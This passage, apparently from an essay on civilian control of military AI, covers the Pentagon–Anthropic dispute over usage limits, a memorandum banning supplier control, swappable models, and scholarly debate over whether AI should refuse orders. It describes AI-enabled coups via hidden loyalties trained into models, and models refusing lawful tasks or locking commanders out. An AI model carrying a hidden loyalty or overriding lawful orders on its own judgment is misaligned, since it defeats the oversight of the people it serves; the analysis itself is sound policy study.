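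The supplier's best argument is that refusing to sell a product is different from commanding its buyer. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail on ice may refuse to supply them for an Arctic truck, and the army can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. In principal-agent terms, a supplier who admits what a product can't do gives the buyer information that buyers usually lack. If the Pentagon punishes that honesty, other suppliers will learn to promise more than their models can deliver. This application of Feaver's model is an inference.

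These arguments conflict less than the two sides' language suggested. Civilians' right to be wrong does not oblige every company to help them, unless Congress compels it by law. A company that states its limits before signing a contract leaves the choice with the government. A company that changes its terms after staffs have built their work around its product has much more power, because rejecting the new terms could disrupt a war. Long notice periods would protect both sides better than a company veto or a blacklist.

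During the dispute, the government complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Press accounts in the court record linked the questioning to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael said the questioning made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. A supplier that asks such questions could serve as one of Feaver's fire alarms, alerting civilians to misuse they hadn't noticed, but suppliers will ask fewer of them if a question can count as evidence of disloyalty.

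### The ban on supplier control

The June memorandum on national security AI turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all the security agencies. The text published by the White House requires them to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can meet these requirements through contracts or "other means."

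A model that runs on government computers and that its maker cannot access should satisfy most of this clause. The clause's effect on usage limits is less clear. A contract term does not disable anything by itself, but a lawsuit based on it could. A refusal trained into a model does prevent some uses, even if the government knew about it when it bought the model. If agencies read the clause as covering such refusals, they could not buy a model that refused even one task they considered lawful.

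Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as targeting companies that keep limiting government use, and says many people saw it as a response to the Anthropic case. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress, so legislators might struggle to learn which suppliers the government still depends on.

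Civilian control gives a government good reason to control a supplier's software. Elected leaders should not discover during an air raid that a company has altered the defenses. But while the clause protects the government's use of AI from outside interference, it does not establish who inside the government may use it, or for what.

### Replaceable models

One technical answer to dependence on a single supplier is to make every model easy to replace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's authority over which AI outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass among models, when versions change, what the system refuses to do, what records it keeps, and who approves the final action.

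A supplier can weaken this authority without intending to. It may build restrictions into a model, change the model's behavior in an update, or use the possibility of withdrawing the model as leverage in a negotiation. It may hold the only information that explains why the model refused a request. Users may also adapt their habits to the product until its limits seem natural.

Wei and Shu would put a layer of state-owned software between the models and the people who use them. Suppose a headquarters wants options for striking a missile launcher. The software sends the request to one or more commercial models and converts their answers to a common format. It then applies the government's own restrictions, refers uncertain cases to a person, records each step and blocks any action until an authorized officer approves. If a supplier leaves, technicians connect another model, and the rules and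 records stay in place. Their practical test is whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

They present no trials, and part of their design relies on methods they keep secret. The Pentagon's experience suggests how slow replacement can be without such preparation. In March it ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. On September 11, it was still preparing to move the last classified work by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

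Spare suppliers' models also need testing, since an untested substitute is little help in a crisis. If three companies each release six versions a year and a proper test takes a team three weeks, testing them all takes 54 weeks of work, more than one team can do in a year. The Pentagon could skip some versions, but its spare models would then be older than the ones it used every day.

The software layer above the models also needs an owner. If a government could replace Claude in a day but needed years to replace Palantir's Maven, it would only have shifted its dependence from Anthropic to Palantir.

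Decision sovereignty also differs from civilian control. Wei and Shu's definition allows the authority to rest with "a state or authorized military institution." A general staff that ran all six parts itself and hid the settings from the president would keep suppliers out but leave civilians with little control. Whoever holds the authority also decides what the system refuses, and could set it to refuse nothing.

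### Why a ruler needs people

Rulers have long depended on people who can refuse orders, and machines that never refuse would change that. A ruler who wants to close a parliament or arrest the opposition needs soldiers to carry out the order, staff officers to plan it and clerks to find the addresses. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn someone. American service members must obey lawful orders and may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

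*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would free a small group from needing their cooperation. A head of government could commission systems that openly answer to one person. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to later models it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

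The effect could begin well before machines replace soldiers. The targeting cell used 20 people to match a staff of more than 2,000. If each member of a staff had a 1 percent chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful plan, independently of the others, at least one person in a staff of 2,000 would almost certainly do so, but the chance would be only 18 percent in a staff of 20. Real people influence one another, so fear could silence the entire larger staff, and one objection seldom stops a determined ruler. But a smaller staff still has fewer people who could warn others.

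Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument is a forecast. A decision aid would take over the planning and paperwork, which in the past required people who might reveal the plot, though it could not physically seize a television station. Software that always complied would do this work even for a president who had lost an election.

### Party control in China

China wants its military to be obedient but not politically neutral. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, not to the government of the day. Mao Zedong set the principle in 1938 that the party commands the gun. The party's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the Central Military Commission, which directs the forces, and political commissars share authority with commanders throughout the army. This is subjective control in Huntington's sense, because it binds officers to a party.

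It has not given the party an officer corps it fully trusts. In October 2025, China's defense ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission. The leadership also doubts its commanders' competence. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Dennis Blasko, a former American army attaché in Beijing, described the "five incapables" that the military criticized in official Chinese sources: some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or handle the unexpected.

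Decision aids appear to offer help with every item on that list. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, examined Chinese military writings in *Artificial Intelligence in Future Chinese Command Decision-Making* (2019) and described a command culture that keeps authority at high levels. She found that information technology had already encouraged senior officers to bypass the levels below them and command units directly. AI could extend this habit by giving a distant headquarters a picture of the battle and a list of options. It could also help a weak local commander act without waiting for instructions.

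The party, like democratic governments, can therefore use AI either to make junior commanders more capable of acting on their own or to reduce their discretion. AI might reduce the loss of military effectiveness that Huntington associated with subjective control if software supplied the expertise and the party kept control. But Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found that Chinese defense specialists worried about poor data and about whether AI systems would be trustworthy in war. The effect on commanders' discretion remains uncertain because published articles show what Chinese specialists discuss, not how commanders use the software.

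Subjective control of a machine could be simpler than subjective control of an officer. A commissar has to guess what a general believes, while a party that owns a model can train it to favor the party's instructions and test thousands of its answers. The party would then have to watch the engineers, who could train it to serve their own loyalties. This extension of subjective control to machines is an inference, and it applies to any government that values loyalty to its leader above loyalty to the law.

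### Whether a machine should judge its orders

Scholars disagree sharply about how far human refusal should go. In Lawfare in 2025, Graham Parsons, who then taught at West Point, argued that political neutrality sometimes obliges the military to resist lawful orders. In his view, neutrality includes a promise to defend civil society, even against civilian authorities.

Schake (2025), in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, replied that letting officers decide which circumstances are exceptional invites insubordination and makes the forces ineffective. She thinks almost nobody in the military is qualified to judge which lawful orders damage democracy. She considers civil-military relations healthy if the president can fire anyone and the military will carry out policies it dislikes. An officer who can't accept a lawful order may resign. In her view, courts and legislators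 should outlaw any lawful orders that threaten democracy, and the military's proper role is "inertness."

Finer's example of the Curragh supports her argument, because the officers who balked there were resisting the policy of an elected government. Officers' willingness to refuse orders can shield a minority from the will of the voters as well as protect a democracy from a usurper.

Maurer's *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025) deals with a president who may be violating the Constitution, the case that Schake's remedy handles least well. Courts and Congress may act too late, or the president may ignore them. Schake discussed what to do about such an "unprincipled principal" with Carrie Lee of the German Marshall Fund on a Lawfare podcast in December 2025, and they agreed that the solution must come from civilian leaders, not the military. Maurer and Schake disagree about what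 happens if those leaders fail.

None of these scholars was writing about machines, so applying their views to AI is an inference. Parsons's position fits AI least well. A model that could reject lawful orders it classified as bad for democracy would have a power that nobody had voted to give to it or to the company that trained it. Schake's objection to a corporal judging the president's policy applies more strongly to software that may run in every headquarters at once.

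Schake's position allows for a machine that refuses unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes such a design for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only as far as the law allows, and should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen," which would break the law for their masters. Current models can interpret ordinary legal language, so engineers would not have to translate every statute into code.

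It is difficult to decide whose reading of the law a model should follow. A contract for "any lawful use" may set only a loose limit, because a department that relies on its own lawyers can find a great deal lawful. A model that always accepted the executive's reading would be no check in Maurer's case, but one that applied its own reading could block a lawful operation because it had the facts wrong. For example, whether an attack on a warehouse is legal may depend on what is inside, and the model may have less information about that than the officer does.

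A narrow rule would avoid many of these errors. The model could refuse only what is plainly criminal on any reading, such as planning the killing of prisoners or the arrest of judges for their rulings. In doubtful cases it would keep advising but refer the legal question to a military lawyer outside the commander's control. This rule would not have stopped the strike on the school at Minab, because the database entry described a naval building and nothing in it looked criminal.

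Schake's idea of inertness also suggests that a model should refuse only by declining to help. If a model declines to draft an arrest list, the commander again needs people who are willing to draft it. A model that locked the commander out or redirected troops to protect parliament would be exercising command. Refusal by a decision aid is therefore less dangerous to civilian control than intervention, as long as enough trained staff remain to do lawful work that the model wrongly refuses.

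When officers disagree about a doubtful order, some obey while others delay or refuse, and this warns their superiors. Even a narrow refusal trained into a model lacks that warning, because copies of the model would probably all respond alike. The person who trained the refusal has in effect decided for all of them in advance, which gives the supplier back some of the influence that the June memorandum was meant to remove.

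Congress could reduce suppliers' influence by writing the list of forbidden tasks itself and requiring independent testers to check every model against it. Companies would then be applying a public law instead of their own terms, and a president could not call a model's refusals a corporate veto. But a government that controls the model can retrain it in weeks, whereas replacing a reluctant officer corps takes years and attracts notice. The refusals would restrain a president only if no one in the executive branch could remove them alone. For example, the law could require testers who report to Congress to approve each new version before the military uses it.
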